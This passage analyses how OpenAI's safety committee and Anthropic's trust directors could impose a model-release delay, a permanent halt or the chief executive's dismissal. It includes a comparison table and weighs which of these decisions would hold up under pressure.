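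An order from OpenAI's committee to delay a release would probably hold for several months, though perhaps not for all six. The committee has clearer power than Anthropic's trustees, but it would face more pressure to give way because OpenAI's finances are weaker. Anthropic could bear the cost of a delay more easily, but its trustees have no direct way to impose one. If the founders strongly opposed a delay, the trustees would probably fail unless all four of their directors had agreed to it before the launch date was set.

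The odds would be different for a permanent halt or the dismissal of the chief executive.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay | The committee can order it | The Trust's four directors can vote for it | An early compromise |
| Permanent halt | The committee can refuse approval indefinitely | The four directors can keep voting against release | Engineers leaving, or a rival's similar model |
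| Dismissal of the chief executive | Reportedly needs two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors | The four directors can vote for it, but he could stay on the board | Staff and investors demanding his return |

A permanent halt would become harder to justify over time. Safeguards usually improve, and once several competitors sold models with the same abilities, keeping this one off the market would protect few people. A controlling body could get much of the same protection by renewing a shorter delay as long as test results remained bad. Each renewal would need fresh evidence, which would make the decision easier to defend.

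Dismissing the chief executive is the riskiest choice, because it shifts the dispute from the model to a person. A body that only wants more time should avoid it if possible. But a chief executive has reason to obey the body's orders partly because it can dismiss him. If he released the model despite an order to wait, the directors would have to dismiss him or show everyone at the company that he could ignore them.
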